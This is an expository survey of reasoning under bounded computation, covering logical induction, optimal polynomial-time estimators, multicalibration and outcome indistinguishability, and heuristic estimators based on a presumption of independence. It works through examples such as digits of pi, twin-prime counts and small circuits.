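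A trader is a program that takes the day number and the prices up to that day and outputs what to buy and sell. It must compute its strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on day n stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.

On any day, the theorems found so far rule out some combinations of true and false sentences. A trader's holdings have a value in each remaining combination. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit over time. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 dollars and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

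The logical induction criterion weakens the Dutch book argument. It allows an opponent who knows a remote digit of pi to win money from a reasoner who does not, and rules out only efficient strategies that keep winning at bounded risk. Hacking had protected the reasoner by counting more worlds as possible. Garrabrant and colleagues do this too, since the combinations of truth values they have not yet ruled out may include undiscovered contradictions, but they also limit opponents to efficient strategies.

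They prove that a computer can produce such a market. Their algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders, admits one more each day, gives each a budget, and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders gain almost nothing under any combination of truth values not yet ruled out. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader might buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, and no price would make it stop trading.

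### Learning before the proof arrives

A logical inductor can recognise a pattern long before it could check the individual cases. For example, a very slow program might return 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although nobody can prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "on input n the program returns 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the run might take millions of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1. If it kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, collect the profit and repeat. The theorem covers every sequence of provable sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time.

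When the truth of the sentences has no such pattern, the market prices them by frequency. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the long-run share of true sentences is p in every infinite selection a trader could make from it, including selections based on prices. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. If the price were well below p on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days while limiting the number of unsettled tickets it held. Its purchases would themselves be such a selection, so a share p of them would pay out, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price were well above p on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

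The digits of pi are the standard example, but the choice of positions matters. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its values at n = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61 and the next is too long to write out. The nth sentence is "the digit of pi at the nth of these positions is a 7". If no trader can find a better way to predict these digits than the one-in-ten frequency, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. The price of each sentence eventually moves to 1 dollar or zero, but only once the proof search has settled that sentence.

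The plain nth digit of pi is different because a program can calculate it in polynomial time. A trader can therefore know the digit on day n, and the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach $1 or $0. Because the exact computation is feasible, the specificity rule narrows the reference class to the single case.

The theorem gives the 10 percent price only if traders with limited time cannot predict the digits of pi at the Ackermann positions. Proving that pi is normal, meaning that every block of digits appears with the frequency expected of random digits, would not establish this. The Ackermann positions are so rare that their digits could all be sevens without affecting the overall frequencies. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112..., is also normal, and anyone can predict its digits.

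### Traders as reference classes

Suppose the market prices every sentence in some sequence at 10 cents, but the sentences at positions divisible by 3 are true 30 percent of the time. A trader that buys only at those positions gains 20 cents a ticket on average. The market can stop this only by raising the price there towards 30 cents, which is the correction the specificity rule requires. Market prices must therefore eventually reflect every reference class that can be selected in polynomial time, but they need not reflect classes that take longer to recognise.

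Changing the set of traders changes the classes. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would also work with traders that run in linear time, though with weaker guarantees. If calculating the nth digit of pi takes more than linear time, such a market could leave its price at 10 cents. A trader with no limits could settle every provable or refutable sentence immediately, and the market would again need logical omniscience to avoid losses. The choice of traders thus has the same role as effectively calculable rules had for Church and a stock of sentences had for Gaifman.

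Traders can also correct prices without knowing anything about the subject. If the ticket for each of the ten possible digits is priced at 20 cents, they can profit, just as an opponent who knew nothing about pi could profit from the careless reasoner. The ten ticket prices must therefore approach a total of 1 dollar, even while nobody can tell which ticket will win.

Frequencies can mislead even when the prices are right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false depending on a single unpredictable digit of pi. Half a dollar is the right price for each sentence. But each block contains more sentences than all the earlier blocks combined, so the share of true sentences keeps rising and falling and never settles at a half. They therefore test the prices only on selections spread out enough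 for earlier cases to be settled before many new ones begin, so that a string of failures within one block counts as little more than a single failure.

### Optimal estimators for a population of questions

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) looks for the most accurate estimate that an efficient program can give. The paper opens with a bet on whether the seven-digit number on a passing licence plate is prime. After ruling out small factors, Kosoy puts the probability that it is prime at about 22 percent.

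Kosoy defines the best estimate relative to a probability distribution over the questions of each size. An estimator's error is the average squared difference between its estimate and the truth, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A polynomial-time estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a lower error by more than a margin that shrinks as the questions grow.

This condition also limits how far the estimates can be off within a reference class. Suppose a rival can recognise a class containing a tenth of the questions, where half the answers are yes but the estimator gives every question 0.3. The rival can answer 0.5 on this class and copy the estimator elsewhere. That lowers the error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, so the estimator is not optimal if the margin is smaller than 0.004. In general, if a rival can recognise a class containing a share q of the questions, an optimal estimator's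 average estimate on that class can differ from the share of yes answers by at most √(margin/q), so the limit is looser for smaller classes.

Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Kosoy proves that they are calibrated under certain conditions, so that among questions with estimates near 0.3, about 30 percent have the answer yes. They also add up correctly for questions that cannot both have the answer yes. Two optimal estimators for the same population of questions can differ only slightly on average. If there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the best efficient estimate for some questions about their hidden inputs is 1/2.

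Kosoy also gives a method for finding an optimal estimator when somebody can generate questions together with their answers. For example, with a function that is hard to reverse, one can choose the input first and then calculate the output. The method tries every program up to a certain length on a sample of solved questions and keeps the one with the lowest squared error. For programs of up to 20 bits, it would test about two million programs on 160,000 examples each, and few useful programs are that short.

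The Benford sentences do not fit this framework because there is only one for each n. An estimator that always answers "yes" has zero error whenever 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1, and one that always answers "no" has zero error otherwise, so in every case one of them is more accurate than an estimate of 0.301. Kosoy shows that a problem of this kind has no optimal estimator unless an efficient program can answer it almost perfectly. An optimal estimator is guaranteed to exist if it can use a short prepared hint for each size, but finding the hint may be impossible. Kosoy's standard therefore needs many questions of each size to average over, whereas a logical inductor averages along a sequence and can work with one question a day.

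### A single question today

Neither approach settles how to judge a single question now. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example is a market that prices every sentence at zero on day 23. By the same theorem, prices could be nonsense for the first billion years, so satisfying the criterion is no evidence that today's price is good. Kosoy's definition has a similar gap, because it concerns what happens as the questions grow.

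There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any price level below 1 dollar, and return a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. Combined with a proof search, this program could decide whether any sentence was provable. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable sentence. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1 dollar, so for some level, the price would be below that level after the returned day. But no program can decide provability for a theory that covers ordinary arithmetic.

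The theorems also don't determine which class to use. The sentence "the program returns 17 on input 32" belongs to two sequences, one that varies only the input and one that varies only the answer. If true sentences are common in one sequence and rare in the other, the two frequencies suggest different probabilities for it. A logical inductor eventually assigns good probabilities to the sentences in both sequences, but its guarantees allow any finite number of mistakes, and this sentence may be one of them.

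Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their algorithm cannot direct its effort towards a question of interest, such as Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Savage had asked for a theory that allowed for the effort that thinking takes. Logical induction limits the computation that opponents may use, but it does not help the reasoner decide which calculation to do next. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and compare it to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but has inspired usable methods.

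Christiano and colleagues raise a different objection in their 2022 paper: such systems "would not automatically recognize intuitively valid heuristic arguments" (reproduced in *ARC paper formalizing the presumption of independence*). For example, one can argue that the roots of the numbers from 101 to 120 are almost evenly spaced, which immediately gives the sum of their first decimal digits. A person can see why this works on first reading. A logical inductor responds to a trader that uses the argument, and that trader's influence depends on its place in the list and its winnings. The hundredth trader starts with a weight of about one part in 10³⁰, so if traders above it bet the other way, it may need many successes before it affects the price.

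Christiano and colleagues also give the reply that the system would come to trust such arguments after seeing them predict well. They add that people can be seen as reasoners in the same position. The reply is sound for a reasoner with unlimited time and a steady supply of similar questions, because a trader can make money from a type of argument that keeps predicting better than the market. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues describe the difference as one between induction, which gives more weight to algorithms that have done well, and deduction from an argument about the quantity itself.

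A trader can build a track record only on questions whose answers become known, and in practice some never will. Nobody can compute the exact distribution of SHA-256's outputs in any realistic time, so no trader will be paid for predicting it. A trader could instead build a record on smaller functions that a computer can check in full. That record should count for SHA-256 only if the smaller functions belong in the same reference class.

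## Reference classes that a limited test can pick out, 2009 to 2025

A logical inductor's probabilities eventually become good, but nobody can calculate when. Researchers in computational complexity and algorithmic fairness obtained firmer guarantees for a large set of cases, such as all the inputs to one program. They worked out how many corrections a predictor needs before its predictions match the actual frequencies in every class that a small circuit can recognise. Work on irreducible patterns had applied a similar restriction to an infinite list of sentences.

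Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) use lending as an example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. If people in some community are, on average, unlikely to repay a loan, a bank's algorithm might give all of them the same low probability of repayment. That probability would be right on average for the community but too low for its creditworthy members. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires the predictions to match actual frequencies in every class of a chosen collection. The classes may overlap, and the collection might contain every class that a circuit with at most a given number of gates can recognise. If a circuit of that size can pick out the creditworthy members from the bank's data, the bank has to give them a higher probability.

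For a program that outputs 0 or 1, the cases are its inputs, and the frequency in a class is the share of the inputs in that class that give 1.

### Agreement on a class and calibration within it

A weaker requirement is plain agreement, which later papers call multiaccuracy. A predictor agrees with a class if its average prediction there is within some tolerance of the actual frequency. The individual predictions can still be poor. Suppose a program returns 1 on half of the 1,000 inputs in a class, and a predictor assigns 0.9 to 500 of them and 0.1 to the other 500, without regard to the outputs. The average prediction is 0.5, which matches the actual frequency, but only about half of the inputs with a prediction of 0.9 return 1.

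Full multicalibration also conditions on the predicted value. Among the members of each class that receive a prediction of 0.9, about 90 percent must return 1, and the same rule applies to every other predicted value. The prediction becomes part of the description of a case, so "inputs in this class with a prediction of 0.9" is a narrower reference class that the predictor must also get right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow exceptions covering a small share of each class, because some predicted values may occur too rarely to check. The predictor in the example fails full multicalibration, but one that assigns 0.5 to all 1,000 inputs passes.

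### Correcting one class at a time

The algorithm for plain agreement starts by predicting 1/2 for every input. For each class in the collection, it compares the average prediction with the frequency of 1s, which it can estimate by running the program on randomly drawn members. When it finds a class where the gap exceeds the tolerance, it adds the gap to every prediction in that class, then sets any prediction above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0. It then checks the classes again and stops when every gap is within the tolerance.

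Correcting one class can spoil the agreement in another that overlaps with it, but the algorithm cannot cycle, because each correction lowers the average squared error. Let x be the prediction for an input and y the program's output. Suppose a class contains a share m of all inputs, and y exceeds x by a on average within it. Adding a to each prediction changes the squared error for an input from (y − x)² to (y − x − a)², a fall of 2a(y − x) − a². The average of y − x in the class is a, so the average fall there is 2a² − a² = a². Averaged over all inputs, the squared error falls by m × a². The same calculation works when a is negative, and cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 only brings them closer to the outputs.

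The average squared error is between 0 and 1. If every class has a mass of at least 0.1 and the algorithm corrects only gaps of at least 0.1, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, so there can be at most 1,000 corrections. If the outputs are 0 or 1 and every prediction starts at 1/2, the initial error is 0.25 and the limit drops to 250. These figures assume that the algorithm knows each gap exactly. With the sampling error that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow, the guaranteed reduction per correction is 3/16 as large, and the limit rises from 250 to about 1,330.

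The bound does not depend on the complexity of the program or the number of classes. Each correction adds to the predictor one circuit that recognises a class and one addition operation, so the finished predictor's size depends mainly on the size of these circuits. After a thousand corrections, the predictor is roughly a thousand times as large as one of them.

Full multicalibration can need more corrections because it corrects smaller groups. Suppose the algorithm sorts predictions into ten bands and ignores any band that holds less than 1 percent of a class. The smallest group it may have to correct then has a mass of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. With a gap of 0.1, the same argument gives an upper limit of 100,000 corrections instead of 1,000.

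Finding the classes to correct can take much more computation than storing the corrections. The number of sampled cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, but the basic algorithm checks every class, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. The number of circuits rises exponentially with their size, so a full search is feasible only for very small ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a faster method for every program would also solve weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever the collection contains a good rule. Researchers believe this problem is hard for many collections. A reasoner may therefore be unable to find a small multicalibrated predictor, even though one always exists.

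### A simple stand-in for any function

The correction algorithm is older than the term multicalibration. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, used it to prove that for every function with values between 0 and 1, however complex, there is a simple function that a given family of tests cannot distinguish from it. In their theorem, a test assigns each input a weight between 0 and 1, and the weighted averages of the two functions differ by at most a tolerance ε for every test in the family.

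Their construction starts with a constant. Whenever some test detects a difference larger than ε, it adds or subtracts a small multiple of that test and cuts off the result at the ends of the range. An argument like the one above limits the number of rounds to about 1/ε². With ε = 0.1, the stand-in combines at most about a hundred tests, however long the original function takes to compute.

A class is a test that gives its members weight 1 and everything else weight 0. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes that passing such tests is the same as plain agreement, except that the tolerance works differently. Because the weighted average runs over all inputs, a gap of 0.5 in a class containing a tenth of them counts as only 0.05. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore does not limit the gap in classes containing less than a tenth of the inputs.

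Trevisan and colleagues stress that the stand-in may be wrong on many inputs, because a small stand-in cannot approximate a function that no small circuit can approximate. The theorem guarantees that the permitted tests cannot separate the inputs where the stand-in is too high from those where it is too low. They also prove that if the function is yes-or-no, none of the tests can predict it with an average error much below half the stand-in's.

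They also show why a stand-in generally has to be at least as complex as the tests. For any size limit, they find a function that a moderately larger circuit computes exactly, but that no circuit within the limit predicts much better than chance. A test that computes this function distinguishes it from every stand-in within the limit.

### When the tests include the program

In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues turned the idea into a standard for predicted probabilities. Someone draws a case at random and gives a test either the real outcome or a simulated one, which is 1 with the predicted probability. The predictor passes if the test's chances of accepting the two differ by at most ε. A predictor can pass even when the real outcomes are deterministic. In the paper's example, half the cases always come out 1 and the rest always 0, but no efficient observer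 can tell the two halves apart. Predicting 1/2 for every case then passes every efficient test.

Suppose that one of the permitted tests runs the program and accepts if the outcome equals the output. It always accepts real outcomes. It accepts simulated ones with probability 1 minus the predictor's average distance from the true outputs, so this distance can be at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the prediction can be on the wrong side of 1/2 for at most 2 percent of inputs. Including the program among the tests therefore makes the predictions nearly exact. Church's selection rules had the same effect on the digits of pi, because he allowed rules that could calculate them.

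The change can be sharp even for a small program, such as one that takes 30 bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. A circuit can calculate this by combining the bits one after another with 29 two-input XOR gates. A circuit with only 28 two-input gates cannot use all 30 bits. Changing a bit that it ignores reverses the program's output but leaves the input in the same class. Every class that such a circuit recognises therefore contains as many inputs for which the program returns 0 as inputs for which it returns 1.

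If the collection contains every class that 28 gates can recognise, predicting 1/2 for each of the roughly one billion inputs matches the frequency in every class exactly. It also satisfies full multicalibration, since every input has the same predicted value. With 29 gates, the collection includes the class of all inputs with an odd number of 1s, where the frequency is 1, and its complement, where the frequency is 0, so the same prediction is off by 0.5 in both.

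Even when the collection leaves out the program, its frequencies can force every prediction to be 0 or 1. Take the AND of two bits, which is 1 only for the input 1, 1. Suppose the collection contains just three classes: all four inputs, the two whose first bit is 1, and the two whose second bit is 1. The frequencies of output 1 in these classes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. To match them, the predictions for all four inputs must add up to 1, and so must the predictions for the two inputs whose first bit is 1. The predictions for the two inputs whose first bit is 0 must therefore both be 0. By the same reasoning, so must the predictions for the two inputs whose second bit is 0. This leaves a prediction of 1 for the input 1, 1, so only the exact output satisfies all three requirements, just as the rodeo figures proved that Alfred had paid.

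### Tests that can question the predictor

Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that checks a program for predicting five-year survival. The board might see only patients' files and outcomes, or also the prediction for each patient. It might also request predictions for other patients, or read the program's code. These four levels of access allow increasingly powerful tests. The first corresponds to plain agreement and the second to multicalibration.

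The table gives upper bounds on the size of a predictor that passes the tests. Here s is the size of the tests, d is the number of bits that describe a case, and c is a constant that may differ between rows. The last row assumes tests whose size is a fixed power of d plus the length of the code.

| What the test receives besides the case and its outcome | Sufficient size of predictor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | c × s/ε² |
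| The prediction for that case | c × s/ε² (Dwork and colleagues) |
| Predictions for q cases of its choice | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| The predictor's code | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) give a higher figure for the second row. They say that all known constructions of full multicalibration need a power of 1/ε greater than 2, such as 4 for one version of the definition.

The size jumps in the third row because the algorithm builds a successful test into the next version of the predictor by replacing each of the test's q queries with a copy of the current predictor. Each round therefore multiplies the size by about q. With q = 10, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the final factor is 10^100.

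Some growth of this type seems unavoidable, because a small test can use the predictor to do calculations that it could not do alone. Dwork and colleagues divide the cases into groups and assign each group a harder function than the last. The first test calculates the first function directly, which forces the predictor to be nearly exact on the first group. The second test queries the predictor for values of the first function and uses them to calculate the second. Each later test uses the previous function in the same way. For the last group, the predictor has to calculate a function far too hard for any of the tests to calculate alone. If counting groups of k mutually connected points in a network is as hard as researchers believe, no fixed power of the tests' size and 1/ε bounds the computation the predictor needs.

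A collection of tests that take little compute can thus force nearly exact predictions for a compute-intensive program. Whether it does depends on how large the tests are and how they may use the predictor.

### Cheaper conditions and larger tests

Recent work has examined whether predictors need full multicalibration. A weaker condition, calibrated multiaccuracy, requires predictions to match outcomes on average within every class, but requires calibration only over the whole population. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, use it to tell two distributions apart from a few samples. An earlier method based on multicalibration had a complexity gap that grew with 1/ε⁶, and theirs reduces this to 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, the gap falls from a million to a hundred, ignoring constants. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and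 Pseudoentropy* (2025) also uses a weaker calibration condition, and extends stand-ins to functions with several output bits. Its size bound is polynomial in the number of input bits and in 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of output bits, so it is manageable for three or four output bits but useless for the 256 that SHA-256 returns.

*Supersimulators* instead looks for predictors that pass tests much larger than themselves. Dwork and Tankala choose the predictor's size after seeing the function. This avoids the 2009 counterexample, which seemed to rule out such predictors but uses a hard function chosen after the size is fixed. Their method can start with a small predictor of size s and look for a test of size up to s^100 that it fails. If there is one, the method builds that test into the predictor and repeats the search with s set to the new size. Each failure lowers the squared error by about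 ε², so with ε = 0.1 there can be only about a hundred failures before some predictor passes.

The theorem's size limit is too large to be useful in practice. A hundred rounds, each raising the size to its hundredth power, give an exponent of 100^100, or 10^200. To be safe, Dwork and Tankala state a limit of n^(10^300) for a function of n bits. A table of all 2^n outputs would be smaller than that unless n exceeded about 10^303. A suitable predictor may be far smaller than the limit, but the proof doesn't show how to find one.

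Dwork and Tankala cite a more modest result for neural networks that follows from the same reasoning. The network with the lowest squared error among all those of a given size is multicalibrated, except at a bounded number of sizes. If that network is miscalibrated on a class, a slightly larger one can have noticeably lower error, and the error can fall that much only a limited number of times. The result applies to the best network of each size, which training may not find.

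In a later paper, Dwork and Tankala consider properties of a function that a circuit can test from the function's values on m random inputs. They prove that, up to a chosen tolerance, any such property depends only on the function's average in each class of some partition of the inputs. The circuit that sorts inputs into these classes is larger than the testing circuit by a factor that depends only on m. When m is fixed and small, a circuit of limited size can therefore pick out reference classes whose averages contain everything relevant to the test, up to that tolerance.

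### Two models that disagree

Two predictors can match the frequency in every class in a collection and still give different probabilities for a large share of cases. Roth and Tolbert argue that such a disagreement provides the evidence needed to reduce it.

Suppose that, on a tenth of all inputs, one model gives a probability of 0.7 and another gives 0.4. Anyone who can run both models can recognise this class of inputs. The actual frequency in the class cannot be close to both 0.7 and 0.4. If sampling shows it is 0.5, the first model is off by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. Changing either model's prediction to 0.5 on these inputs would lower its squared error.

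Suppose two models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of cases. Roth and Tolbert divide those cases by which model's prediction is higher, so that the differences don't cancel in the average. At least one of the two parts contains a share of at least ε/2 of all cases. The models' average predictions there differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is off by more than ε/2. Correcting it lowers that model's squared error by at least ε/2 × (ε/2)² = ε³/8. Repeating this therefore ends with two models that rarely disagree by much and are at least as accurate as the originals.

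Roth and Tolbert consider models with an initial squared error of at most 0.1 and set a target of agreement to within 0.05 on 95 percent of cases. Leaving out constant factors, they estimate that reaching this target with 95 percent confidence takes 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points. With the constant in the argument above, the limit is 6,400 corrections per model, which a computer can still make quickly.

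Someone who makes many predictions therefore doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between two widely different models that fit the data equally well, because more data can always show that at least one of them is wrong. But two models can agree with each other and still both be far from the truth on individual cases. For example, two models that both predict 1/2 for the 30-bit program agree perfectly, and both are off by 1/2 on every input.

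The argument also does not apply to a single case. Suppose two models agree on all of the billion 30-bit inputs except one, where one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.2. The class on which they disagree contains only that input, so random sampling will almost certainly miss it, and correcting the prediction would barely change the squared error. Every bound in this line of work ignores classes below some minimum size, so none requires either prediction to change. Running the program on that input would settle the disagreement, but the predictor was meant to avoid that computation.

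Another obstacle is that all these guarantees are averages over some distribution of cases, so a predictor that does well on random inputs can be badly wrong on a rare type. A reasoner with only one question still faces the reference class problem, because somebody has to decide which population the question came from.

Sampling also requires solved cases, and there are none for a program that takes too much computation to run even once. A predictor would have to learn from smaller versions of the problem, as with the distribution of SHA-256's outputs, and none of these theorems shows that its accuracy would carry over to the full version.

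## Heuristic estimators, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues estimated a chance of about 63 percent that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256 return 256 zeros. They used only the structure of the function, and no feasible number of samples could show whether such an input exists. SHA-256 passes its input through a long series of simple operations. Treating the inputs to each operation as independent gives an estimate of how often each intermediate bit is 1. The estimate is one half for nearly all of them, including the 256 output bits. If the output bits are also independent of each other, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2^-256. If the results for all 2^256 inputs are independent too, at least one input produces all zeros with probability 1 − (1 − 2^-256)^(2^256), which is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

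Every step uses the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. Under this rule, the probability that two events both happen is estimated as the product of their probabilities, and the average of the product of two numerical quantities as the product of their averages. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the rule in a 2012 blog post, and Christiano and colleagues asked whether a program could apply it in general. They proposed the heuristic estimator, a program that presumes independence wherever the arguments it receives show no relation and revises its estimate when a new argument shows one.

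### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, about 1 in every ln x whole numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding up these probabilities for every x below a million gives about 6,200 pairs.

The two events are related. Primes above 2 are odd, and x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Both are odd half the time, whereas independence implies a quarter, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because neither number is a multiple of 3 in a third of cases, whereas independence implies (2/3)² = 4/9. Each larger prime also lowers the estimate, but by less.

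| Divisibility taken into account | Correction | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,200 |
| By 2 | × 2 | 12,500 |
| By 2 and 3 | × 3/4 | 9,400 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | × 15/16 | 8,800 |
| By every prime | – | 8,200 |

The true number is 8,169. Here arguments narrow the estimate, as smaller reference classes did before. The default treats x as a typical whole number of its size, and the first argument accounts for whether x is odd. But the reasoner never counts twin primes among the odd numbers. The reasoner uses the one relation the argument supplies and relies on the presumption of independence for everything else.

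The resulting probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility of an overlooked relation. The same default applied to x and x + 1 gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but one number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. In a less obvious failure, a chain of independence assumptions gives probability 1 that the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, when it has none. Solutions are strongly related because every large one would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

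### What an estimator has to accept

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't assess a statement without one, while a heuristic estimator always returns a number. The estimator takes a set of arguments because any single argument may need correcting, as the factor of 2 did in the estimate for twin primes.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that such a program should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant. Its estimates should be linear, so the estimate of aX + bY should be a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. Repeating or reordering the arguments, or adding an irrelevant one, should not change an estimate. If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates. The last property, respect for proofs, is that anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 should be able to turn it into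 an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it. The paper does not formally define when an argument is irrelevant or when no argument relates X to Y.

An estimator that respects proofs, satisfies linearity and gets constants right must return a quantity's exact value once it is given the full computation. Suppose X is a program's output on some input, and a run returns 17. A complete record of the run proves that X − 17 and 17 − X are both at least 0, so the estimator must estimate X as exactly 17, and no further argument can change that estimate. For an average over all n-bit inputs, the records of all 2^n runs have the same effect.

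The estimator need not carry out that calculation itself. Neyman notes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) that unless one of the arguments contains the computation, an estimate for a circuit on one fixed input may differ from the circuit's output, even though the output is easy to compute. Christiano and colleagues (2024) apply this to arithmetic, where the estimate of 2 must be 2 but the estimate of 2 × 2 need not be 4.

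Under the specificity rule, a reasoner who had the code and the input had to run the program. With a heuristic estimator, the reasoner no longer has to, because the estimate depends only on the arguments supplied, much as Gaifman's probabilities depended on a set of sentences. The compute budget limits how many arguments the reasoner can find and process, and the presumption of independence provides an estimate at every stage.

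### A circuit with three inputs

The three-input circuit from the 2022 paper is small enough to trace in full. It returns 1 on two of its eight inputs. Its last gate is an XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ. Two AND gates supply those inputs. Here is one wiring, with inputs a, b and c, that gives the paper's figures.

| Gate | Estimate under independence | True share of 1s |
|---|---|---|
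| P: a or b | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Q: b or c | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| S: a differs from c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First AND: P and S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Second AND: Q and S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output: the two ANDs differ | 30/64 | 16/64 (2/8) |

Assuming independence gives the right share for every gate except the last. If the two AND gates were independent, they would differ with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But S feeds into both, so whenever S is 0, both return 0 and cannot differ.

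Given an argument based on the shared input, the reasoner can treat the two cases separately. When S is 0, the output is 0. When S is 1, the AND gates copy P and Q, and if those are unrelated, they differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. Since S is 1 half the time, the new estimate is 3/16, or 12/64. This is too low by 4/64, whereas the previous estimate was too high by 14/64. This step follows a second rule of Tao's, to presume that events with a known common cause are independent once that cause is fixed.

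A further argument removes the remaining error. When S is 1, exactly one of a and c is 1, so one of P and Q is 1 and the other equals b. P and Q then differ only when b is 0, which happens half the time, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Running the circuit on all eight inputs would have been just as quick. For larger circuits that add and multiply numbers, Christiano and colleagues describe several levels of bookkeeping between assuming full independence and having full knowledge. The table shows roughly how many operations each level requires for a circuit with m gates. It also includes exhaustive evaluation of a yes-or-no circuit for comparison.

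| What the reasoner tracks | Operations | With 1,000 gates |
|---|---|---|
| The average of each gate | m | 1,000 |
| Also the relations between k chosen pairs | m + k | 3,000 if k is 2,000 |
| Also the relations between all pairs | m² | 1 million |
| Also the relations among all triples | at least of order m³ | 1 billion |
| The output on every n-bit input | m × 2^n | 1 trillion if n is 30 |

In the second row, the argument is the list of pairs to track. A good list can capture most of what matters with a small fraction of the computation needed to track every pair. When the relations are among large groups of gates, tracking only selected relations can reduce the work from exponential to polynomial.

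Leaving out relations can also produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each average 0 and their squares each average 1. The products XY and YZ both average 0.9, and nobody has tracked XZ, so the estimator assumes it averages 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative. X and Z are both so closely correlated with Y that they must also be correlated with each other. Setting the average of XZ to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 raises the estimate to 0.42.

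This repair causes a polynomial slowdown for pairs, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for larger groups that avoided an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would discard the information behind them and break linearity. Their most general method tracks joint statistics called cumulants and has every property on their list except respect for proofs.

### One hundred evaluated inputs

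Suppose somebody evaluates a yes-or-no circuit on 100 of its 2^n inputs and gets the outputs y₁ to y₁₀₀. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives the estimate that a heuristic estimator of the intended type should return for the circuit's average output:

(½ × (2^n − 100) + y₁ + … + y₁₀₀) / 2^n

The formula uses the true output for each of the 100 evaluated inputs and the default of one half for the rest. The earlier example of summing twenty digits used the same rule. If all 100 outputs are 1 and the circuit has 7 input bits, the estimate is 0.89, because the reasoner has checked 100 of the 128 possible inputs. With 10 bits it is 0.55, and with 30 bits it is 0.50000005. Sampling would give 1 in all three cases, because it relies on the unchecked inputs resembling the checked ones.

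Sampling is a better basis for betting here. If only half of a 30-bit circuit's inputs gave 1, 100 random inputs would all give 1 about once in 10^30 attempts. Even if 95 percent gave 1, they would all do so only 0.6 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues agree that such a sample is much more convincing than a heuristic argument, since no overlooked relation can invalidate it. They would also abandon the usual estimate for twin primes if the pairs stopped appearing beyond some point.

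Wu's formula is better than a sample average when someone has picked the inputs. If a person searched for 100 inputs that return 1, the sample average is useless, but the formula still gives a sensible estimate, because each output is a known term in the sum however it was found. Structural estimates can also handle rare events. Telling a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 would take about 2^256 samples, but an argument about a circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly.

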